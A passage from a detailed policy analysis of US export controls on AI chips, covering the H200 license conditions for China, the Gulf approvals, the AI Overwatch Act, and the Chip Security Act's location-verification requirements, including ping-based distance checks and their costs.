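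It is also unclear whether BIS could have handled the reports the rule required. The government had begun to prepare, and *New BIS License Types C76*, a Census Bureau bulletin, introduced export filing codes for the universal and national authorizations. But checking reports is harder than collecting them, and the Commerce Department had once required supercomputer owners to keep detailed logs and then stopped reading them. Under the Diffusion Rule, each authorization holder would have filed four reports a year, some covering hundreds of thousands of chips.

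Later smuggling also cannot show that enforcement would have kept chips out of China. A smuggler would probably not have applied for a national authorization, because small orders would have been more attractive. Six front companies with one certificate each could together have bought 10,000 H100s a year. The rule made all subsidiaries of one parent share a single limit, but a smuggler could have avoided this by registering each company under a different owner. BIS would have had the six names, because it would have received notice before any shipment of about 200 H100s or more, but it would still have had to work out that the companies were connected.

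## Chip sales to China and the Gulf on negotiated conditions

After the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, it made separate deals for several of the largest foreign chip sales. Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H200 if the exporter gave BIS a list of assurances and BIS approved the sale. Companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could buy more powerful chips on terms negotiated for each of them. BIS published its conditions for China but can check few of them there. It probably has better access in the Gulf but has published little about the terms of those sales.

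### What the exporter promises

President Trump announced on December 8, 2025, that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and AMD its similar MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule on these sales took effect on January 15, 2026. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the agency, said in a press release that sales "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

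An exporter that meets every condition gets a case-by-case review, but BIS may still refuse the license. BIS relies on statements from different people for different conditions, and it can check some conditions more fully than others after delivery.

| Condition | Who vouches for it | What BIS can check once the chips are in China |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is below the limits on processing power and memory bandwidth | Exporter and an independent US laboratory | Model and serial number, if China admits inspectors |
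| US customers have enough supply, and exports take no factory capacity from them | Exporter | The exporter's own orders and production records |
| China and Macau receive at most half the computing power sold to US customers in the same product | Exporter | The exporter's sales records |
| No military, weapons-related or Entity List users, on site or remotely | Exporter | Little without the operator's customer accounts |
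| The buyer screens its customers | Buyer, through the exporter | Whether a procedure exists on paper |
| BIS receives a list of remote users linked to China, Russia and six other places | Buyer or another party, through the exporter | The names on the list, but not any missing from it |
| A cloud operator keeps trained models from unauthorized parties | Exporter, relying on the operator | Almost nothing |
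| The site is physically secure | Exporter, describing the buyer's site | The guards and locks, on a visit |

BIS is best able to check the conditions that protect American customers, because the exporter keeps the relevant records. The conditions on users are much harder to check. Tang and Tran point out that chips can move after import and that shell companies can hide who benefits. China's policy of military-civil fusion, which encourages civilian companies and the armed forces to share technology, also makes it hard to tell which users are military.

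The laboratory test is strict by comparison. The laboratory chooses its own sample from each batch and is allowed to earn only its testing fee from the sale. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, and exporters using it then lose access to case-by-case review until they find another. After delivery, however, the rule doesn't require reports or give inspectors the right to enter the buyer's site. An individual license may add such terms. Nvidia has software that can indicate which country a chip is in, but according to Tang and Tran it appears to work only on the newer Blackwell generation.

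BIS expected the rule to bring in about 100 more applications a year and to add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. That would not be long enough to examine how a large Chinese cloud company screens its customers, though agencies often produce these estimates by formula.

The condition on trained models applies when the buyer rents out computing power. The exporter must then verify that neither the buyer nor its cloud customers will transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the license application, unless BIS agrees. Chinese laboratories often publish their weights for anyone to download, but read literally, the condition would stop a cloud company from publishing the weights of a model it had trained on H200s. BIS would struggle to prove a breach, because it could not tell from a published model which chips had trained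 it.

### Large approvals, small deliveries

For ten months, the public did not know how many chips BIS had approved. On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing data for December 2025 through May 2026. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that exporters asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China and that BIS approved more than 879,000. The committee also alleged that Nvidia had asked to sell through companies that may have been fronts for smugglers.

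Tang and Tran had cited an estimate that the rule would let China buy just under a million H200s. Approvals came close to that figure within six months, although they also included AMD's chips. The 50% limit therefore allowed a very large trade, partly because it is based on all units sold in the United States since the chip's launch.

AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31% of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said this share cast doubt on whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review. The department replied that its rule imposes significant additional security requirements. Both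 statements can be true, because the rule excludes military users as BIS defines them but does not mention the Pentagon's list, so a company on that list can still qualify.

Approval also did not guarantee delivery. In July, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent did not receive their roughly 10,000 H200s each until the summer. By November, Nvidia had stopped shipping.

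Beijing limited the trade more tightly than Washington did. Tang and Tran describe reports that Chinese regulators told companies to avoid foreign chips unless strictly necessary and approved some imports only if the buyer also bought Chinese chips, under a "70:30" ratio. By August, China was issuing import licenses case by case. Each company had to keep most of its US-licensed chips outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Many were to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware). BIS counts Hong Kong as part of China, so it considered those chips to have already reached China.

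China's import limits weaken the main penalty behind the American conditions. BIS can threaten to cut off future chips to a buyer that breaks its promises. The threat may worry Tencent, which wants more chips, but it is a poor way to persuade the Chinese government to admit inspectors while that government is keeping the chips out itself.

### The Gulf approvals

American officials have more leverage in the Gulf than in China, because Gulf governments want many American chips and have no chip industry of their own to protect. Officials began using this leverage before Trump's second term. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, under a binding assurance agreement developed with the US and Emirati governments. By then, G42 had said it was removing Chinese equipment from its systems and had sold its investments in China.

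In May 2025 the United States and the Emirates announced a five-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 would build it, and the Commerce Department said American companies would operate the data centers and sell cloud services from them. The Emirates also promised to align their security rules with American ones, prevent diversion, and finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those at home. Press reports described a preliminary plan for up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies.

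The United States licensed an American operator before it licensed local companies. Microsoft said it received permission in September 2025 to ship the Emirates the equivalent of 60,400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. That is roughly 19,000 H100s in total processing performance. On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, a state-owned Saudi AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. Each company's allowance was more than two and a half times what a country could have bought with ordinary licenses under the Diffusion Rule.

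The department announced that both approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS would enforce. It did not say in the announcement how often the companies must report, whether they must name their customers or whether inspectors may arrive unannounced. BIS has published terms covering all of these points, at least in outline, for its validated data center program, so it is hard to see why the basic terms for G42 and Humain need to be secret. Guard schedules and network plans do need to be secret, because publishing them would help an attacker.

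G42 runs a compliance program called the Regulated Technology Environment, and in 2026 it announced an assurance framework. A buyer's own framework can give BIS something definite to inspect, but its value depends on whether the license makes it binding and whether an outsider can test G42's compliance and report a failure to BIS without G42's approval.

#### Why American operators matter

When Microsoft runs a data center in Abu Dhabi, it keeps the customer accounts and usage records, and it is subject to American courts. BIS can fine it or restrict its other exports without Emirati help, so Microsoft could lose far more than the revenue from that site. A local company that owns its chips has less at stake in the United States, so for enforcement BIS depends more on the host government and on the company's wish to buy the next generation of chips.

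An American operator still sells computing power, so it has a commercial reason to accept questionable customers. Having an American operator makes it easier to obtain records and impose penalties, but someone still has to review those records.

### What the government may ask for a license

The US government has asked for money as well as monitoring in return for export licenses. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from selling two weaker chips, the H20 and the MI308, to China. On $1 billion of sales, the government would receive $150 million, regardless of how much work it took to issue the license.

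Such a payment conflicts with two legal rules. The Export Control Reform Act forbids BIS to charge a fee in connection with submitting, processing or considering a license application. The Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State," and the Supreme Court has enforced that ban strictly. In 1998 it struck down a harbor charge on exports because the government based the charge on the value of the cargo instead of the port services the exporter used. A share of revenue has the same defect because it also depends on the value of the exports.

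Neither rule makes an exception for payments that a company agrees to make, and a company that cannot sell without a license has limited freedom to refuse. It would be hard to find someone to challenge the deal in court. The companies that paid would risk their licenses by suing, and others would have trouble showing that the payment had injured them. The Act also exempts most BIS decisions from ordinary judicial review. Later that August, Nvidia told investors that the government had not yet published a regulation to put the arrangement into effect.

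For the H200, the administration relied instead on the 25% import tariff charged when the chips enter the United States for testing. The tariff exempts chips that support American industry, as Baker McKenzie explains. An exporter cannot avoid the tariff by shipping straight from Taiwan to China, because BIS offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States.

An import duty on the chips is easier to defend than a share of revenue, because Congress has let the president impose tariffs on imports that threaten national security. A challenger could still argue that the duty is in effect an export tax if the chips are only passing through the United States.

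Neither rule prevents BIS from asking for information. Reports, customer lists and inspections bring the Treasury no money, and the Act lets BIS take other actions needed to carry out export controls. Exporters must pay the testing laboratory, but that money goes to a private company for a service. The government therefore has a much stronger legal case for requesting monitoring than for requesting a share of the sale.

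### How the AI Overwatch Act would limit such bargains

Mast's AI Overwatch Act would require BIS to explain its deals to Congress before completing them. The version he offered as an amendment to the annual defense bill in June 2026 covers chip sales to companies that are located in China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or that have their headquarters or ultimate parent there. The State Department could add other countries that are under a US arms embargo.

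*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, 2026) would require BIS to refuse every license for data center chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more, and for chips first sold after January 1, 2026, with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Nvidia could not get around the limit by designing a new chip for China, even one with a third of the H200's power. The H200 itself would remain eligible for a license because it launched earlier and has a TPP of about 15,800.

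If BIS wanted to let Tencent buy 50,000 H200s, it would have to send the application, the proposed license and all its conditions to one committee in each chamber of Congress at least 30 days before approval, or 60 days during the summer. It would have to certify that "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" ensured that Tencent did not support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly. It would also have to certify that the government had no information suggesting that Tencent did so, which would be difficult because Tencent is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

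Congress could block the sale by enacting a joint resolution, but the president could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The certifications would probably restrain BIS more than the threat of a resolution would, because an official would have to put a judgment about Tencent in writing and supply the analysis behind it.

Mast's text would also cancel every existing license for these buyers and freeze new ones until 14 days after the Commerce Department sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. The text sets no deadline, so the department could shorten the freeze by finishing the strategy quickly.

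The text would have little effect on the approvals for G42 and Humain, because neither the Emirates nor Saudi Arabia is on the list of countries. But under it, "trusted" American companies would no longer need a license for chips they own and control in the Gulf. To qualify, a company would have to keep most of its computing power in the United States, screen its customers, meet security standards and undergo an annual audit or attestation. Microsoft could then expand in Abu Dhabi under published standards while G42 continued to negotiate.

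The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an earlier version of the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January, despite opposition from the White House (Roll Call, 2026). The committee says the bill would write security requirements from the H200 rule into law (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act*, 2026). In July, Senator Jim Banks added his version to the Senate's defense bill for fiscal year 2027 (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The Chinese embassy objected to "inserting negative content about China" into the legislation (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

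On December 8, 2026, a senior House Republican released a defense bill with three chip measures, and the House could vote on it that week, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) lists the measures as the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act (on checking where chips are), and a bill on chipmaking equipment. The Overwatch Act was close to passage but not yet law, and its terms may have changed since June. Mast's text banned Blackwell-class sales with no end date, whereas *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes a ban of at least 18 months.

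### Negotiated terms compared with general rules

The clearest advantage of a negotiated deal is speed. BIS put the H200 policy into effect 38 days after the president announced it, while the Commerce Department took 18 months to rescind the Diffusion Rule formally. Officials can also fit the terms to the buyer, for example by making one company remove its Chinese equipment without imposing the same requirement on a company that has none.

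Secrecy makes the results hard to judge. In August, James understood that the US licenses allowed each Chinese company up to 100,000 H200s, but Mast's data later showed 150,000 for Tencent. According to the Office of Rep. Meeks, leaders of the responsible committees can obtain licenses and their conditions on request. Researchers, competitors and foreign governments cannot. A data center operator in Malaysia therefore cannot look up what G42 promised and offer the same. It may conclude that political connections mattered more than security, and the investment pledges that accompanied the Emirati deal are some reason to think so.

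Bargains are also easy to reverse. The United States restricted H20 sales in April 2025, allowed them that summer in exchange for a share of the revenue, and opened the way for sales of the stronger H200 in January 2026. By December, Congress was close to passing a bill that, in its June version, would have canceled the resulting licenses. The government benefits from the power to stop sales when a buyer misbehaves, but a buyer that expects the terms to change anyway has little reason to spend heavily on logging systems and audits.

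Under the H200 rule, BIS published the conditions and then negotiated each license privately. The same approach could work in the Gulf. BIS could publish minimum duties for any foreign owner of a large cluster, including regular inventories, customer lists and outside audits, and negotiate only the number of chips and any extra safeguards. Officials could no longer waive monitoring for a favored buyer, but they could still require extra safeguards from a risky one.

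## The Chip Security Act and checks on where chips are

The H200 rule sets conditions for a sale but requires no reports on where the chips are afterward. The Chip Security Act would partly fill that gap by requiring some check on nearly every advanced AI chip sold abroad. The check, such as an inspection or an electronic signal, would need to be able to reveal whether someone had illegally diverted the chip to China or another country under a US arms embargo. On December 9, 2026, Congress was close to passing the Act as part of the annual defense bill.

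### The bill's path through Congress

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the bill in May 2025. According to the House text, in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), the sponsors wanted to catch smugglers and hoped that better checks would let the United States loosen export controls and send its partners larger shipments.

That August, Huizenga reworked the bill as an amendment to the defense bill for fiscal year 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a discussion draft, would have let the Commerce Department keep a record of exported chips, but the drafters had left themselves a question in the text: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" The defense bill became law that year without the Act.

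In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act, a week after federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote in *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), while Bill Huizenga's office gave the result as 42 to 0 in *UNANIMOUS*. Huizenga filed another version on June 28 as an amendment to the fiscal year 2027 defense bill.

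In 2025, Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that kept a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, out of that year's defense bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). This time, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Members of both parties had also criticized Nvidia's Jensen Huang over whether the company had complied with export controls.

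House leaders included the Act in the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which they released on December 8. Shepardson and Freifeld describe the provisions as new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Negotiators may have changed some of the terms Huizenga proposed in June.

### How the requirements changed

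| | May 2025 bill | August 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for requiring checks | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year |
| What a check must show | Where the chip is | Where the chip is | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern" |
| Permitted methods | Any mechanism that verifies location | On-site audits, certifications by US companies, pings, or others the Commerce Department accepts | Much the same list, with attestations also open to other entities the department considers reliable |
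| Reports of diversion to BIS | Mandatory for license holders | Mandatory for license holders | Left to the department |
| Kill switches | Not required, but the department must study ways to alter illicitly acquired chips | The Act does not direct the department to require them | The Act does not direct the department to require them |

If the June version became law on January 1, 2027, the Commerce Department would have to send Congress a report on the available methods by July 30, propose a rule by September 28 and issue a final rule by January 1, 2028. The original bill, if enacted on the same date, would have required checks by June 30, 2027. In the June version, the checks are due on the same day as the final rule, so exporters would have no time to prepare for the final terms unless the department finished the rule early. Stronger checks could take much longer, because the department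 would have until 2029 to assess possible improvements and then two more years to require them.

The March version already had the one-year deadline. In a blog post, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) argues that this is far too slow for a technology that changes as fast as AI. Rehman also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, because a buyer who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand. Neither flaw is fatal, since the deadlines are upper limits and an audit can be both periodic and unannounced, but the department would have to require surprise visits itself.

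A change between March and June matters more. The March version, in the passage Rehman quotes, called for checks "to the maximum extent practicable". Huizenga's June amendment limits that duty to what is consistent with the recommendations the Commerce Department sends to Congress, so the department would have a large say in how strict its own obligation was. An administration that wanted to sell more chips could recommend light checks and then require nothing stricter.

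The purpose of the check also became narrower. Suppose a licensed buyer in Malaysia secretly sells its chips to a company in Thailand that isn't authorized to own them. Under the original bill, a license holder that found out would have had to tell BIS, because the chips were in the wrong place and with the wrong user. Under the June text, the check is meant to detect diversion to a "destination of concern", a country under a US arms embargo or any other the department adds. A check that found the chips in Thailand would satisfy this text, even if the Thai company planned to send them on to China the following month.

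The June version broadened the duty to report but left the department to decide whether to impose it. The first two versions required license holders to report promptly once they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or had been tampered with. Under the June version, the department "may" include a reporting duty in its final rule. If it does, a company would have to report whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a destination of concern, after a reasonable time for repairs. That would catch more smuggling, since a diverted chip is more likely to stop responding than to leave its seller with credible evidence. But if the department left the duty out, an exporter could run the checks and not disclose a worrying result until someone asked.

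All three versions would allow but not require the department to keep a record of every exported chip, with its location and current user. Under the original bill, the information would have come only from license holders. Under the June text, the department could demand it from almost anyone who designs, makes, sells, guards or distributes the chips. A complete record would give BIS more information than it has ever had about AI hardware abroad, but would not show who was renting the chips or what they were using them for.

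The June text does not cover chips inside the United States, ordinary central processors, network switches, or chips not designed or marketed for data centers. A contract manufacturer such as TSMC has no duties unless it also designs the chip. Violations carry the same penalties as other breaches of export law. The department can waive the requirements, but only if it finds that they unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and that its other export powers have failed to deal with competition from unregulated foreign chips. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

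#### What the kill-switch clause does

A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely. Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside an approved area. The May 2025 bill required neither, but it directed the Commerce Department to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, and disabling a chip is one way to do that.

By the end of August the drafters had dropped that study. They added a clause saying that nothing in the Act directs the department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability, such as a kill switch or geofencing. The June text keeps the clause, along with another under which the department does not have to require physical changes to hardware for location checks.

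The clause makes clear that the Act does not oblige the department to require a kill switch. The department could still require one under its other powers, which a separate clause preserves. To give foreign buyers a firm guarantee, Congress would have to bar the department from requiring kill switches at all.

### How a chip proves its distance from a server

The most technical method on the list, ping-based location verification, works in four steps.

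1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result. The server can tell from the signature which chip answered, and because the number is new, nobody can reuse an old reply.
3. The server measures the time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply.
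4. It multiplies that time by the speed of the signal and divides by two, because the signal had to travel both ways.

Maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 1,000 kilometers round trip, so the chip is within 500 kilometers of the server. The real distance is usually much shorter, because cables take detours, network equipment adds delay and the chip needs a moment to sign. A very cautious regulator might use the speed of light in a vacuum instead, in case part of the route is faster than fiber, which would raise the limit to 750 kilometers.

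Suppose a chip is licensed for a data center in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the server is across the strait in Singapore. A reply within 5 milliseconds rules out China, because even Sanya, on the southern coast of Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometers away. The round trip over fiber to a chip in Shenzhen, roughly 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 kilometers, which includes Shenzhen, but it could still be in Johor on a congested network. The server would repeat the test many times and keep the fastest reply, since a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is near. If even the fastest reply is slow, that is only a reason to investigate further.

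The test is harder to use near borders. Hanoi is about 140 kilometers from China, so a server there would need a reply in under 1.4 milliseconds to rule out the chip being across the border. A 2-millisecond reply would show only that the chip is within 200 kilometers, a range that includes a strip of southern China. For data centers near a border, BIS might have to rely on inspections or place servers inside or very close to them.

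### Chips that do not answer

A chip can reply only when it has power and a network connection. Avellar and Grunewald warn that timing reveals little about chips that are being shipped or stored in a warehouse before installation. A reseller who diverts chips during this period doesn't have to defeat the timing check. To notice the diversion, BIS or the exporter would need a deadline for each chip's first reply, and someone would have to follow up on chips that missed it.

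A chip may fail to respond to a location check because it was stolen, because it broke, or because an honest customer, such as a bank, keeps its systems off the internet for security. Avellar and Grunewald suggest layering several methods, with constant timing checks first, occasional video inspections as backup, and visits for high-risk exports or when something looks wrong. Visits are not foolproof, as prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that smugglers showed inspectors dummy servers. Video is easier to fake than a visit, and AI can now generate it.

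If someone extracted the chip's key or altered the software that answers, the server might accept even a prompt reply from the wrong place. Chipmakers can make both attacks much harder, but the June text does not require the department to demand hardware changes. The first checks would therefore probably have to rely on whatever protection existing chips have.

Knowing where a chip is also doesn't reveal who is using it. When his committee approved the bill, Brian Mast said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that Americans need confidence that exported chips do not end up with the Chinese military. Timing checks can help address the physical movement of chips across a border, but not remote access to them.

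### The Georgetown study

In October 2026 Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, published a comparison of ways to locate exported chips. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed Feldgoise about the results. The team reviewed five families of methods:

- physical inspections
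- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and pings

The researchers asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. All the others fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability. The researchers recommended that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets all four criteria, which for now means inspections or pings.

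The Chip Security Act is more permissive. A large American cloud company could comply by periodically attesting that it had accounted for all its chips, if the Commerce Department was satisfied that it kept continuous and secure control of them. The company would presumably base that statement on its own inventory system, and CSET did not think inventory tools were secure enough. Accepting the statement could still be reasonable for a company such as Microsoft, which has much to lose in American courts if it lies. The case is weaker for the other entities that the June text lets the department treat as reliable. The text requires proof of control by an American company even when one of these other entities makes the statement, so it is unclear whether a foreign operator that runs its own data center could use this method.

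CSET also criticizes mail-in inspections more strongly than Avellar and Grunewald criticize short-notice return requests, though the two ideas sound very similar. The idea is appealing because a customer would have to bring a chip back from Shenzhen before returning it. But a returned chip shows only that one chip could be sent back, not where the thousands of others are, and a smuggler with enough warning might retrieve it.

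#### Pings against inspections

The CSET team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modeling what pings and physical inspections would cost and how many diverted chips each method should detect. In every scenario, pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections.

An example with invented numbers shows why the result might be so one-sided. If smugglers had emptied ten of 500 foreign data centers that held 200 chips each, 2,000 chips would be missing. At $20,000 per visit, a $1 million budget would pay for 50 visits. Inspectors who chose sites at random would expect to find one of the ten empty sites, and so 200 missing chips. A ping system that cost the same and covered all 500 sites would flag 1,000 missing chips even if it missed half of them. Inspections would do better only if the ping system missed more than 90%.

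The ping system would also raise false alarms. If 1% of the 98,000 honest chips failed to answer, BIS would get another 980 alerts, nearly as many as the real ones. Investigators could sort out some of these quickly, since a site where all 200 chips went silent at once looks different from a few scattered faults. For the rest, they would have to call the operator or send someone. CSET sees inspections as a useful supplement to pings, especially for following up.

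Feldgoise told Tavenner that pings have serious limitations. The simulations are also uncertain because nobody knows how many chips smugglers divert, and Feldgoise called the amount of smuggling that location checks would deter "unknowable". The ten million scenarios are combinations of assumptions rather than observations. The ranking does not depend on one guess about smuggling or the price of a visit, which is reassuring, but the simulations cannot correct for a weakness that the model leaves out, such as a method of deception that works on every chip of the same design.

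CSET does not expect location checks to end smuggling. Feldgoise said the goal of enforcement is to detect and disrupt large smuggling rings, and that location checks help by supplying leads and making smugglers spend money on evasion. By that standard, a check that misses many single chips can still be worthwhile if it detects when a whole data center's worth has disappeared.

### What the checks would cost

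The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that also published Avellar and Grunewald's work, has estimated the cost of the ping method. According to its *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Spread over 100,000 exported chips, that is less than $10 per chip, and the chips typically sell for tens of thousands of dollars each.

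The estimate is so low because the chips already exist, and the system mainly needs software and some servers in the right places. But it is a rough figure from an introductory paper, and a working program would have other costs. Exporters would have to update the list of chips as customers replaced broken ones, and data centers would have to let the signals through their security systems. Someone would also have to call or travel to investigate each alert that couldn't be explained from a desk. If BIS received a thousand of these a year, investigating them could easily cost more than the servers.

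Even at ten times the IAPS estimate, pings would cost little compared with the chips, so cost is a much weaker objection to the method than doubts about its reliability. The June text would require the Commerce Department to analyze the costs of possible methods before proposing a rule, which should produce a better estimate than anyone has now.

### Whether the technology is ready

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the main American chip industry group, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives who worked with him on the technical questions privately told him that they could implement the measures. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report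 Says* (2026) relays his account from an interview in MIT Technology Review.

Foster summed up their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", but they put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation, and Foster wants the bill to pass, so that conversation alone would be a poor basis for a regulation. But Nvidia's own products make Foster's account plausible. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool that customers can install to monitor their chips across data centers. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip is in but would not elaborate on whether the technology could prevent smuggling.

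The industry group and Nvidia's engineers may also have had different things in mind. Getting an Nvidia chip to answer a server is an engineering task for one company, and a technology that works well in that company's tests can still be untested as a worldwide enforcement system. The mandate would apply to every designer of advanced AI chips and to products that may pass through several resellers, including in countries whose laws restrict sending data abroad. The June text tries to address those laws by telling the Commerce Department to be flexible where they apply.

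The disagreement could have legal consequences because the Act would require only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law. If the department accepted the industry's view that pings were not yet feasible, it could let exporters rely on audits and attestations for the first few years. If it accepted Foster's account, it would have good grounds to require pings from at least Nvidia, since the June text lets it set different requirements for different companies.

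Fleet Intelligence would not be enough by itself. A customer who chooses to install it probably has nothing to hide, and one who plans to resell the chips in Shenzhen can decline. This problem is common in voluntary monitoring, and BIS could address it fairly directly by requiring the buyer, as a license condition, to install the software and keep it running. BIS would then have to prevent the buyer from falsifying the results, which matters much less when an operator uses the tool to look after its own machines.

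Some of the companies that call the technology ready want to sell it. For example, Lucid Computing, a startup that offers location verification for AI chips, would gain customers from a federal mandate. That is a reason to discount its assurances, but chipmakers have an interest too, because tracking may reduce their sales. A trial would be more informative than either side's statements. The Commerce Department could run the checks on several thousand chips in a few countries, let outside engineers try to defeat them, and publish the success rate without the details of the attacks.

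The June text would require the department to estimate what it would cost to tamper with or circumvent the checks on a large scale, but only as part of the assessment due two years after enactment. By then the first checks would have been compulsory for a year. The estimate would be more useful in the first report, before the department decided which methods to accept.

### Security risks and the "backdoor" dispute

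A backdoor is a way into a device that the device's owner does not know about or control. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20. The regulator pointed to calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, but published no evidence that the H20 contained a backdoor. Nvidia replied within days that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches, and its security chief argued that chips should never have them because hackers would look for a way to use them.

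Beijing had its own reasons to discourage purchases of American chips, but its concern had some basis, because the bill then before Congress would have required the Commerce Department to study ways to alter chips after their sale. The August draft, dated four weeks after the summons, drops this study and adds the clause on kill switches. American critics, including Nvidia, were also objecting to kill switches during those weeks, so it is unclear whose complaints had more effect.

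Much of the dispute comes from treating location checks and kill switches as the same thing. Supporters of location checks point out that a timing reply need not expose a customer's data or let anyone control the chip. A kill switch has to accept outside commands, so anyone who steals the right credentials could shut down a hospital's or a bank's computers. Nvidia's warning about hackers is therefore a strong argument against kill switches but a much weaker one against timing replies.

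Security critics can still object that any function a chip offers to the network may contain a flaw. Avellar and Grunewald answer that the timing method relies on existing chips' ability to prove their identity, so it adds little that an attacker could not already reach. That is persuasive for the chip itself, but the servers and records would be new, and a list of the locations and users of every large group of American chips abroad would interest foreign spies and saboteurs. The June text requires the department to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity when it develops the later, enhanced checks, but it contains no equally direct instruction for the record of chips.

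The protection against insecure mechanisms also became slightly weaker. Under the August 2025 draft, nothing in the Act required a mechanism that would "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. In June the wording became "meaningfully undermine", so the exclusion would no longer cover a mechanism that made a chip a little less secure.

Publishing the software would let customers confirm that it does only what Nvidia describes. That would not be enough to reassure a government that distrusts Washington, because a later update could add something else, and a chip's identity is hard to forge partly because of hardware that customers cannot easily examine. Buyers could ask for the right to inspect and refuse updates, but the exporter would then need a way to tell careful customers from those disabling the check.

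The United States might provoke this dispute and learn very little by checking chips in China, because the June text also covers licensed H200s that are already where they are allowed to be. The department can vary the checks by region, so it could ask for a lighter method in China and save the more demanding ones for places such as Malaysia.

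## The November 2026 rule on remote access and the measurement of compute

Location checks cannot detect when a prohibited company rents chips over the internet, and US export law left such rentals largely unrestricted for more than 17 years. Since November 19, 2026, sellers have needed a license to supply advanced AI chips to any foreign data center that they know will provide large amounts of computing power to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

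### Why renting a chip was not an export

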